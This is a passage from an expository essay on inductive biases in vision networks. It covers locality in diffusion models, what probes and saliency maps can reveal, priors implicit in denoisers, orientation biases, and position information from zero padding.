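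It is also unclear where in the initial weights such a bias sits. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, studied a form of meta-learning that adjusts only the initial weights. They trained a transformer to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". Starting from meta-learned weights, the transformer learned a new pair of numbers in one step.

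They then took the weights of the network adapted to the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). The resulting network produced sequences of 1 and 6, although no one had trained it on that pair. Tenenbaum and McCoy propose that the bias lies partly in how the meta-learned starting point organises the weights that later learning can reach. If this is also true of vision networks, someone who examined only the initial weights might find no separate part that holds the bias.

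### Locality in diffusion models

The reasons a trained network is local can also be hard to separate, as a dispute about image generators shows. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Engineers train the model by adding noise to images and adjusting the network to remove the noise.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) start from the puzzle that real diffusion models make new images, although a perfect network could only reproduce its training images. With a finite training set, the best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images. Apart from a rescaling, an image at distance D from the noisy one gets a weight proportional to exp(−D² / 2s²), where s is the noise level. If the squared distances to two training images are 100 and 104, the nearer image counts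 about 2.7 times as much when s² is 2, and about 22,000 times as much when s² is 0.2. As the noise falls, a single training image gets almost all the weight, and the estimate approaches a copy of it.

Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two constraints of convolution, locality and equivariance. They worked out the best estimate for a network that uses only a small patch around each pixel (locality) and treats all positions alike (equivariance). Such a network compares each patch with patches from anywhere in the training images, so different parts of the output can follow different images. If four regions are too far apart to affect each other and each can follow either of two training images, 16 results are possible, and 14 of them are new. A network with equivariance but not locality would produce only shifted copies of the training images.

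To test the theory, they gave their formula and a trained network the same initial noise and compared the resulting images. For the best-matching convolutional networks on four sets of images, the median r², a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96. For networks that also had self-attention, it was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The theory also explains why these models draw people with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, the network uses only small patches of the image, which don't show how many limbs a person has. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts this account of convolutional models.

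In *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trace the locality instead to the statistics of the data. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also examines the data to explain why denoising can be local.

A very simple denoiser shows how data could have this effect. Suppose it estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of all the noisy pixels, with no restriction on the weights. If C is the table of covariances between clean pixels and s² is the variance of the noise, the weights with the smallest average squared error are

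C(C + s²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity table. Take three pixels in a row, each with a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the ends. When s² is 0.1, the best estimate of the first pixel gives weights of about 0.80, 0.13 and 0.02 to the three pixels. When s² is 1, the weights are 0.38, 0.20 and 0.12, so the denoiser looks further away when there is more noise. If the second and third pixels swap places in every image, their weights swap too. This denoiser is local only if the images are.

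Researchers could test the two explanations by changing the wiring and the images separately. If locality comes from convolution, a network without convolution should lack it even when trained on photographs. If locality comes from the data, that network should become local anyway, and a convolutional network should use more distant pixels when distant pixels in its training images are strongly related. Researchers could measure locality by changing one input pixel at a time and recording how much each output pixel changes.

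Kamb and Ganguli's close match does not show whether trained networks rely on local patches because of their architecture or because of what they learned, since the patch size was calibrated at each stage of denoising. The match shows that the networks behave as if they used only patches of about that size. But a deep convolutional network may receive input from a larger region and have learned from the data to ignore most of it. The result for networks with self-attention does not separate the two explanations either, because those networks also contain convolutions.

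The data explanation has limits too. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained an ordinary dense network on photographs and it did not become local, although its task was classification rather than denoising. So image statistics can produce locality only in a learner that can pick them up.

### Does the same work imply the same content?

These experiments can be used to argue that wiring has content. Suppose that the zeros in Neyshabur's dense network represent the fact that distant pixels are less closely related than nearby ones. The missing connections of a convolutional network restrict its filters in much the same way. If content depends on what a structure does, the missing connections should represent that fact as well.

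The same similarity can be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. Orlandi would deny that the learned zeros represent anything, and could infer that the missing connections don't either. Marr and Poggio's network gives this inference some appeal, because adding layers for larger disparities and setting all their weights to zero would not change its output. If those zeros had content, the missing layers would too. The comparison therefore shows at most that either both the learned zeros and the missing connections have content or neither does.

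Two networks can give the same answer for every image and still have different inductive biases, because an inductive bias affects what a network learns. When d'Ascoli and colleagues converted their convolutional network into a dense one, its answers stayed the same, but the dense version could then learn silhouettes outside the original windows, which the convolutional version could never do.

Someone can accept that the learned zeros have content but deny that the wiring does, because the two have different histories. On Shea's account, a structure can get its content partly from the learning or selection that kept it in place. Training kept Neyshabur's zeros because they suited the photographs. In a convolutional network, an engineer removed the connections, but design can also give a structure a function.

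Trockman and Kolter's experiment makes history look less decisive. One of their networks started with attention weights that another network had learned, and the other with weights from a formula that imitated such weights. If learning gives the pattern its content, it is unclear whether the formula inherits that content in the way that a hand-drawn copy of a map still shows the town. Someone who thinks history determines content could say that it does, because Trockman and Kolter took the pattern from trained networks. The content would then depend on facts about the researchers that don't affect how either network classifies an image.

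Another reply is that a representation must be alterable, and training can change a zero weight but not a missing connection. But engineers usually stop adjusting a network's weights before they put it to use, and it would be odd if the weights lost their content then. d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained a version of ConViT whose attention layers stayed frozen in their initial local pattern. Trained on all of ImageNet, it reached 78.6% accuracy, nearly as much as the ordinary transformer. Freezing made the pattern as fixed as wiring but didn't change what the pattern did to an image. If "alterable" only means that an engineer could change the part, wiring is alterable too.

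The most effective reply is that networks with the same behaviour can differ in causal structure, which Evans and Davies's test examines. A convolutional network and its dense equivalent give the same output for every image. But changing one of a filter's nine weights in the convolutional network changes the response at every position, while the dense network has a separate copy of that weight for each position, so changing one copy affects only that position. A theory that ties content to common causes can therefore treat the two networks differently.

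Surprisingly, this favours the convolutional network, because the shared weight is a single state that contributes to many responses. But that weight stores part of a filter, such as an edge detector. No single weight represents the fact that edges look alike everywhere. Locality has no common cause in either network, since each missing connection or zero weight affects only one pair of units.

The argument is stronger when two structures match in their internal causes as well as their outputs, as the number d and the soldered wire did in the hypothetical networks. Then only a difference in history or alterability could justify saying that one has content and the other doesn't. ConViT's g is more like d than the missing connections are, because it is a single number that controls how much a head relies on position across the whole image. But like Candogan and colleagues' γ, it has no obvious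 value at which it would be true.

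## What a probe can recover and what it cannot

An engineer can read a network's wiring from its code, but the code does not show what the network's activations carry about an image. Researchers usually investigate that with a probe, which has a simple formal description. Let x be an image, h(x) the list of activations that one layer produces for it, and z(x) a label that the researcher has attached to it, such as 1 if the lamp is above and 0 if it is below. A linear probe predicts the label by computing

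softmax(A h(x) + b),

where A is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The result is a probability for each label. Fitting adjusts only A and b, and leaves the network's own weights alone. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share of new images for which the most probable label matches z(x).

Suppose a layer's two units give the average brightness of the upper and lower halves of a disc, and every disc in the collection is a bump. A probe that subtracts the lower half from the upper half will recover the lamp's direction perfectly. On hollows, the same probe would be wrong every time, because light from above brightens the bottom of a hollow. The probe recovers the direction of the shading, which matches the lamp's direction only for bumps. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn more generally that probes detect correlations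 rather than causal variables. A probe also starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, so it can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

### What a good score is worth

If the lamp is above in 80% of the images, a probe that always answers "above" scores 80%. A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

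| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have scored well on almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but was more selective on the second, at 31.4. A vision researcher could build a similar control by giving each of several hundred objects a random label and testing the probe on new photographs of the same objects.

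The random-label control also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has one label in the control task, so the two tasks require different skills. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on random labels fell substantially when the language model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Some experiments still show a clear gap between real and shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained networks on tasks such as parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones). Probes for the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes for shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

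*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that activations encode a property. That inference is too strong if "encode" implies that the network helped produce the information. A linear probe on raw pixels would also show high selectivity, because it would easily find the direction of a disc's shading but struggle with random labels.

The untrained baseline addresses this by making the same measurement on a network with random weights. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) trained small vision transformers to fill in the missing centres of images, and fitted linear probes to predict the size of the finished network's error on each missing patch. The probes accounted for 6.4% of the variation in error before training and 20.1% afterwards, so about a third of the final score required no learning.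 When the task was to classify the images, the figures were 0.5% and 18.9%, so nearly all of the score came from training.

A probe's score on an untrained network reflects both what the architecture contributes and what was already in the pixels. To separate the two, a researcher needs to probe the pixels as well. The answer may depend on the probe, as it did with the random convolutional network that helped a nearest-neighbour classifier but not a linear one.

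Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also measured the activations without fitting a probe. They computed 256 weighted sums of the activations, using random weights that stayed fixed throughout training, and checked how well each sum tracked the final errors. In the classification task, these sums predicted almost nothing before or after training, while the fitted probes improved greatly, so training had made the information available to a classifier fitted to find it but not to one chosen at random.

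Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe can't detect whether exactly one of two units is active, because no weighted sum and threshold gets more than three of the four combinations right. A larger probe can, but a large enough probe attached to raw pixels is itself a vision network, and its success would show only that the task is possible.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let Bayes's rule choose the probe. They score a set of activations h and a type of probe P together by the evidence,

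p(z | h, P) = ∫ p(z | h, θ) p(θ | P) dθ,

which is the probability that the probe would produce the correct labels z if its weights θ came from a prior chosen before fitting. Suppose ten images each have one of two labels. A very flexible probe that was equally likely to produce any of the 1,024 possible labellings would have an evidence of 1/1,024. A simpler probe that could produce only four labellings, one of them correct, would have an evidence of 1/4. A simple probe that could not produce the correct labelling at all would score zero. The method therefore rewards a probe for being simple only if its simplicity suits the activations.

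Immer and colleagues define the inductive bias of a set of activations as the highest evidence that any type of probe achieves with them. Across 28 language tasks, random activations never beat those of a trained model, although they sometimes had in earlier probing studies.

"Inductive bias" here means how much a network's activations help a new learner, the probe, with one task, which differs from the term's meaning when applied to a network's wiring. A convolutional network and its dense copy would therefore get the same score, although they differ in what they can learn from further training.

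### Explanations that survive random weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is, for each pixel, how much the score for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. People tend to trust a map that outlines the object the network named.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the untrained baseline to these pictures. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. The gradient maps changed, as they should if they reflect what the network has learned. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative values while tracing a score back to the pixels, did not change even when every weight was random. With some other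 methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, as though the network had used them to recognise the digit.

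Adebayo and colleagues trace part of the effect to convolution. In a small example in the spirit of their analysis, a row of pixels steps from a brightness of 1 to 5. An arbitrary filter multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 3, then subtracts the pixel and its right neighbour. The network replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Far from the step, every result is positive, and the total's gradient with respect to each pixel is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The two windows centred next to the step give −3 and −7, which the network replaces with zero, so the gradients of the four nearest pixels become −2, −1, 3 and 2. The gradient map is flat except at the step, which makes the network look like an edge detector although nobody trained or designed it to find edges.

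Such a map contains information about the architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that it could be useful for that purpose. It is misleading as evidence of what the network has learned. Passing the test proves less than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights of a vision transformer greatly changed its saliency maps, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but a map that depends on the weights could still highlight the wrong pixels.

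### Why a probe cannot find a fixed constraint

Even a probe that passes every control cannot detect a constraint that is the same for every image, such as a layer's use of the same filter at every position. Within one network, the constraint never varies, so its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with the activations. This argument follows from the definition of mutual information and extends Harding's remark about constants, but it is not a finding of the probing studies. To train such a probe, a researcher would have to give every image the same label, so a probe that ignored the activations would score 100%.

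The constraint affects the activations, since different wiring would have produced different ones, but that difference would show up only between networks. A probe compares images within one network, so it can recover what the constraint helps to compute but not the constraint itself. A probe of Marr and Poggio's network could recover the disparity at each position, which the uniqueness rule helps to determine, but no label that varies from image to image corresponds to the rule.

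The same argument applies to what a network has learned, because the weights are as constant as the wiring once training ends. In the hypothetical network that estimated the light in each image, a probe could recover the estimate but not the constant 2 that set its default. So the fact that probes don't find architectural priors gives us no reason to think that learned regularities are represented and architectural priors are not.

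### Comparing networks that differ in the constraint

The information is zero only because the constraint does not vary within a network. A researcher can make it vary across networks, as with the networks trained under different lighting, by building many networks and sharing filters across positions in only half of them. The researcher can then label each network by whether it shares filters, and test whether a classifier can predict that label from the network's responses to a fixed set of images.

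Comparing networks with a probe is harder than ordinary probing, and not only because it takes more computing. The fifth unit in one network may play the same role as the ninetieth in another, so a classifier can't compare their activations unit by unit. Changing the architecture also tends to change the number of weights and the course of training. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) uses only one architecture for this reason, calling controlled comparison "delicate".

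Changing one feature of a single design is safer. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that transformer-based image generators that generalised well tended to have local attention. To test the connection, it restricted some attention layers to a small window around each patch. Generalisation improved, and the generated images were better when training data were scarce. This shows that the constraint affects what the network learns, but not whether anything in the network represents the constraint.

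### Finding the images a network treats alike

Another way to study a constraint is to measure its effect on the network's responses. If T is a transformation such as a shift, then

‖f(Tx) − T f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

measures how far a layer f is from being equivariant to it. A convolutional layer whose image wraps round at the edges scores zero for whole-pixel shifts, whatever its weights are. A dense layer with random weights generally does not, although training could bring its score close to zero. Repeating the measurement with many sets of random weights therefore shows whether the wiring guarantees the equivariance or the weights happen to produce it.

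That approach works only for transformations the researcher thinks of testing. To find others, researchers can generate images that a network treats alike. They start with a photograph and a different image, then adjust the second image's pixels until some layer responds to both in the same way. The adjusted image is called a model metamer. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier work, metamers from the late layers of standard convolutional networks were unrecognisable to people and to other networks.

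Tausani and colleagues developed a method that searches for images as different as possible from a reference image while keeping one unit's response nearly the same. The unit was usually an output unit of ResNet50, such as the one for "cup". An image generator turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary search adjusted the numbers. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, the images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. When it maximised the difference in a middle layer's activations, they differed in texture, and when it did the same for a late layer, they differed in pose.

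The invariances also depended on training. Tausani and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50 with one trained on images that had been altered to fool it. Images from the second network were easier for people and other networks to recognise when the search worked on pixels, but this advantage shrank when it worked on deeper layers. The two networks have the same architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the difference.

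These images are not perfect evidence of invariance. For 77 output units of the specially trained network, the response to the generated images was on average 34% below the response to the reference. The search was also limited to images the generator could produce. Because the generator had learned from naturalistic pictures, the search might miss an invariance to some very unnatural pattern.

### Reading a prior from errors

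If a network estimates something from noisy input, its systematic errors can reveal a prior. For an estimator that follows Bayes's rule with bell-shaped curves, as in the lamp example, the average error at a true direction t is

(m − t) × n² / (s² + n²),

where m and s are the mean and spread of the prior and n is the noise. The error vanishes where t equals m, and the way it grows with the noise gives s. The earlier estimates for a lamp at 30° imply average errors of −6° and, with doubled noise, −15°, which both fit a prior spread of 20°.

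This is easier with an artificial network than with a human observer, because the researcher controls the noise in the pixels. But the researcher still has to convert that known amount of noise into an uncertainty about the lamp, and the network may not respond sensibly to noise that was absent from its training data.

The conversion is unnecessary if the network's task is to estimate the image itself. A denoiser receives y, a clean image x plus random noise of variance σ², and returns an estimate x̂(y). The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, build on a result from 1961 that this best estimate satisfies

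x̂(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient ∇ log p(y) points in the direction in which log p(y) rises fastest, so the denoiser moves each image towards more probable ones.

The proof starts from the fact that p(y) adds up, over all clean images x, the prior probability of x times the probability of noise equal to y − x. For bell-shaped noise, differentiating with respect to y multiplies each term by (x − y) / σ², which gives

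∇p(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) p(x, y) dx.

Dividing by p(y) turns the left side into ∇ log p(y) and the integral into the average of x − y given y, which is x̂(y) − y. Multiplying by σ² gives the result.

The same formula applies to the lamp example. Its readings have a variance of 400 + 100 = 500, so at 30° the slope of the log density is −30/500 = −0.06. Multiplying by the noise variance of 100 gives the correction of −6°.

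Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli used the formula to draw images from a trained network's prior. They started from random noise, applied part of the denoiser's correction, usually added a little new noise, and repeated. A convolutional denoiser trained on patches of photographs produced sharp contours, junctions and shading, and one trained on handwritten digits produced digits. With extra steps that kept the known measurements fixed, the same procedure filled in missing pixels and sharpened blurred images without further training.

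The formula is exact only for the best possible denoiser, which a trained network approximates. The density p(y) is the prior over clean images, blurred more at higher noise levels. We can therefore test whether a system relies on one prior by checking that its corrections at every noise level imply blurred versions of the same prior. The device that always multiplied its reading by 0.8 fails this check, because its corrections imply a prior spread of 20° when the noise is 10° and 40° when the noise is 20°.

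Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli note that a denoiser's prior combines the effects of the training images, the architecture, the training objective and the training algorithm. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) showed that trained denoisers break an image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and fill its uniform regions, then shrink some of these patterns to remove noise. The networks did this even when trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so this bias does not come from the images. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* did not find the same bias in transformers, which suggests that it depends on the convolutional design of the earlier networks.

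A denoiser gives only the slope of the log density, so it does not directly measure how probable an image is. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trains a network to output −log p(y) itself. Training fits the output's rates of change, with respect to both the image and the noise, to values implied by the data, which makes it possible to fix the overall scale of the probabilities. Because the output can be too high or too low for a given image, this network is a better candidate for representing probability than an ordinary denoiser. The distribution as a whole is still spread over the weights.

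The denoising formula does not specify how the denoiser works internally. A giant look-up table of best estimates would satisfy the formula perfectly, so a precise prior recovered from a denoiser's behaviour need not be stored in any separate part of the denoiser.

### Changing the activations

Harding's test for use requires removing the information that a probe has found. If v is the direction a linear probe relies on, scaled to a length of 1, researchers can remove the activations' component along it by computing

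h′ = h − (v · h) v.

If removing the probe's direction makes the network's answers worse, the network was using something along that direction. Even if the answers don't get worse, the network may still use the property. Suppose two units both carry the lamp's direction and the probe relies on only one of them. Removing that unit's activity leaves the other intact, and a newly fitted probe would find the information there. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test".

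A successful intervention shows that a state affects the network's output, but not what the state represents. Suppose researchers find a direction in a network's activations that predicts the position of the lamp lighting a disc. When they reverse the activity along it, the network classifies a bump as a hollow. The state might represent the lamp as above, the disc as brighter at the top, or the surface as convex, because changing any of these could change the answer. Further tests can narrow the choice. If the same change makes the network reinterpret a shadow elsewhere in the image, the state probably concerns the lamp and not just the shape of the disc.

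"The lamp is above" and "the lamp is where it usually is" are different contents, but they are true of the same images unless some test images have unusual lighting. If two contents agree in every situation the network could meet, no test can distinguish them, because they predict the same result for every intervention. Choosing between them takes a theory of content, such as an account of what the state has the function of tracking.

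Converting a trained convolutional layer into an equivalent dense one removes the weight-sharing constraint without changing any output. The constraint affects what the network learns during training, so the relevant intervention is to remove it and retrain the network.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small dense network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that needs a more complicated calculation. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in activations and the hard feature for about 5%. Methods that find the largest sources of variation, such as principal component analysis, showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

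The imbalance also makes comparisons between networks misleading. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by how their activations differ between pairs of inputs. The network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. They suggest this may help explain why different architectures match brain activity about equally well, since simple features could dominate all their activations.

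Causal experiments can still miss weakly represented features, because researchers usually choose which features to test using the same methods that overlook the weak ones. A strong change to one feature can also hide the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause of the behaviour.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as their extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate state corresponds to a definite value and helps produce the answer, but the encryption is designed so that nobody can read the value without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and real networks probably favour simpler formats, but it proves that a system can use information that no simple probe would find. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely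 as possible and then checking which parts of it the known features explain. To study a preference for overhead light, for example, researchers would list every task the preference affects before looking for a state that affects them all.

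## Regularities found in trained convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers have found several regularities in trained vision networks. They can sometimes identify the source of a regularity by changing the training images or the architecture. The clearest case concerns edge orientation.

### Vertical and horizontal edges

Natural scenes contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones, and people notice a small tilt more easily in a vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one. Psychologists call this the oblique effect, and it also occurs in cats, octopuses and goldfish. In some experiments, people judged a noisy pattern to be closer to vertical or horizontal than it was, as a Bayesian prior matched to natural scenes would predict. Other experiments have found shifts in the opposite direction.

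Animal studies do not settle whether experience causes the oblique effect. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) point out that kittens reared among lines of a single orientation develop an altered mix of orientation-tuned neurons. But rearing animals in complete darkness can produce an even larger excess of neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal.

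Henderson and Serences used VGG-16, a convolutional network, because they could control its training images. They trained four copies on upright ImageNet photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5°, and four on photographs rotated by 45°. They hid the borders of each photograph with a round mask because the borders would have added straight edges.

To measure how sensitive each layer was to a small tilt, they computed its Fisher information. For one unit, this is

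(change in average response per degree)² / (variance of the response).

If tilting an edge by 4° raises a unit's average response from 10 to 14, the response rises by 1 per degree. If the variance is 4, the unit contributes 1² / 4 = 0.25 to the layer's total, which is the sum over its units. A unit contributes nothing at the orientation it responds to most, because its response curve is flat there.

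In the middle and deep layers, sensitivity was highest near the orientations most common in the training images. Rotating these images by 22.5° or 45° moved the peaks by the same amount. More units were tuned to the common orientations than to others, and the most selective units also tended to be tuned to the common orientations.

Untrained copies of VGG-16 showed only a weak preference for vertical and horizontal orientations, which appeared in the later layers. Henderson and Serences measured this preference as (P − B) / (P + B), where P is the Fisher information near vertical and horizontal and B is the information at orientations 22.5° away. At the deepest layer, it was more than five times as large in a standard trained VGG-16 as in the untrained copies. All the networks had the same architecture, so the training images must have determined which orientations the trained ones favoured.

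Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found the same preference for vertical and horizontal orientations in VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. Networks with random weights lacked the preference, and shuffling the trained weights within each layer destroyed it. But the architecture contributed more to their results than to those of Henderson and Serences. When they retrained networks on photographs rotated by 45°, sensitivity to diagonals increased, but some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal orientations remained.

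They traced a part of the effect that does not depend on learning to pooling layers with overlapping windows, as in AlexNet. These layers oversample a rectangular grid, which favours horizontal and vertical orientations. VGG-16 normally uses non-overlapping windows, which may be why Henderson and Serences saw a cleaner shift.

The effects of architecture and training data are easier to separate for hue, because the layout of the pixel grid should not favour any colour. Benjamin and colleagues found that a trained ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues common in ImageNet. After they shifted the hue of every training pixel by 90° around the colour wheel and trained the network again, its sensitivity shifted too.

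### Why training favours common features

Benjamin and colleagues argue that gradual learning is enough to make a network more sensitive to common features. Another possible explanation is that the network has limited capacity and uses it where it is needed most. They doubt that this fully explains the effect, since large networks can memorise millions of images of random noise.

Their simplest example is a network that has to reproduce its input and could do so perfectly. Suppose the images vary along two independent components, such as overall brightness and fine texture. Let v be the variance of a component across the training images and w the fraction of it that the network reproduces. With a learning rate of η, each step of training changes w to

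w + ηv(1 − w),

so the missing fraction, 1 − w, shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηv. If η is 0.1 and the variances are 4 and 1, the network reproduces about 92% of the first component after five steps and 41% of the second. After 100 steps, it reproduces nearly all of both. The network is therefore more sensitive to the more variable component only because training stopped early. The two-pixel generator also learned the average brightness before the difference, but there the wiring set the order, whereas here the images do.

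In real photographs, a common feature may also be more useful for recognising objects. To separate the effects of frequency and usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer network to sort striped patterns into 60 bins by orientation. Some orientations appeared more often, but the researchers removed more of the labels for those orientations so that the training set contained equal total information about each one. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

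### Does the network represent vertical edges as common?

The networks' sensitivity carries information about their training images. Someone who knew only that a network had been trained on one of the three sets of photographs, each equally likely, could identify the set from the position of the network's sensitivity peaks. Identifying the set provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information.

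The sensitivity is harder to interpret as a record of how common each orientation is. According to one theory of efficient coding, Fisher information should be proportional to the square of the prior probability. But Henderson and Serences found that in deep layers, sensitivity peaked about 5° to either side of vertical and horizontal and dipped exactly at them, because many narrowly tuned units had the flat peaks of their tuning curves there. If sensitivity recorded how common each orientation is, the network would represent exactly vertical edges as rarer than slightly tilted ones, which is false of its training images. Henderson and Serences offer the more plausible interpretation that the network has become good at detecting common edges without needing to measure their exact orientation.

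Benjamin and colleagues showed that sensitivity also depends on how long training lasts and how useful a feature is for the task. A rare but useful orientation could therefore produce the same sensitivity as a common but less useful one, and measuring sensitivity alone can't distinguish the two cases.

An excess of units tuned to one orientation can nevertheless act like a prior. Suppose a later stage estimates an edge's orientation by averaging the preferred orientations of the active units, weighted by their activity. An edge tilted 10° from vertical activates a unit tuned to 0° (vertical) and a unit tuned to 20° equally, so the estimate is 10°. If training has produced a second unit tuned to 0°, the estimate becomes (0 + 0 + 20) / 3, or about 6.7°. This is closer to vertical, although the later stage receives no figure for how common vertical edges are.

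In this example, each active unit represents the edge in the current image and can misrepresent it. The excess of units tuned to vertical is harder to classify. Rescorla could call it an implicit encoding of the prior, while Orlandi could call it a bias in how images lead to estimates. Removing the second unit would restore the estimate to 10°, as both would predict.

It is also uncertain how much the trained networks rely on this excess. Henderson and Serences found that it had appeared by step 50,000 of 400,000 in training, before the network's performance had levelled off. That timing is consistent with the excess helping the network recognise objects, but also with it being a by-product of learning common features first. Researchers could test this by reducing the excess and checking whether recognition suffers.

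### Position from the edge of the image

Islam, Jia and Bruce showed that trained convolutional networks carry a great deal of information about position in the image, even though each filter applies the same weights everywhere. They traced much of this information to zero padding, the border of zeros around the image.

A small example shows how a border can produce a map of positions. Take a row of five pixels, all with a brightness of 1, and a filter that adds each pixel to its left neighbour. The first pixel has no left neighbour, so the padding supplies a zero. Four layers of this filter give

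1, 2, 2, 2, 2
1, 3, 4, 4, 4
1, 4, 7, 8, 8
1, 5, 11, 15, 16.

The original row is uniform, but after four layers each position has a different value, and the values increase from left to right. Engineers did not put coordinates into the network, and the filter has the same weights at every position.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether trained networks contain such maps. They froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a probe, a single layer of 3×3 filters without padding, to the activations. The probe was trained to output the same picture for every image, one that brightens steadily from left to right. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts all the positions in the right order and 0 if its output is unrelated to position.

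| Input to the probe | Photographs | Plain white images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels alone | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| VGG16 trained to classify | 0.742 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-152 trained to classify | 0.933 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| VGG16 trained to label every pixel | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

The plain white images provide the strongest evidence, because they contain no objects from which the probe could infer a position. In VGG16, position was also easier to recover from deeper layers. On photographs, a probe of the first of five stages scored 0.101 and a probe of the last scored 0.657, as expected if the border's influence spreads from layer to layer.

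When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG16 without changing its weights, the score on photographs fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Adding a border of zeros to the probe raised its score on bare pixels from 0.012 to 0.274. Padding can therefore create information about position even in the probe, so Islam and colleagues left it out of the probe in their main experiments. The source of the remaining 0.381 is less clear. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, draws the stronger conclusion that networks without padding cannot encode position.

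Padding is a fixed part of the network that helps produce the position information in the activations. A probe can recover this information because position varies within each image, but it cannot detect the padding itself, which is the same for every image.

Position was much easier to recover from VGG16 when it was trained to label every pixel than when it was trained to classify photographs, although the padding was the same. Position helps with labelling pixels, since sky is usually above grass. Training seems to have strengthened a position signal that the padding supplied by accident.

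### Does a network use its position signal?

Islam and colleagues tested whether networks need padding by training VGG networks with and without it on two tasks that depend on position. The first task was to find the most eye-catching object in a photograph. Without padding, the score on one standard test set fell from 0.78 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second task was to label every pixel. Without padding, the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 23.1% to 12.3%.

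These drops are large, but they do not isolate the use of position. Without padding, the output of every 3×3 layer is two pixels narrower and shorter than its input, and pixels near the border contribute to fewer outputs. Either effect could make a network do worse even if it never used position.

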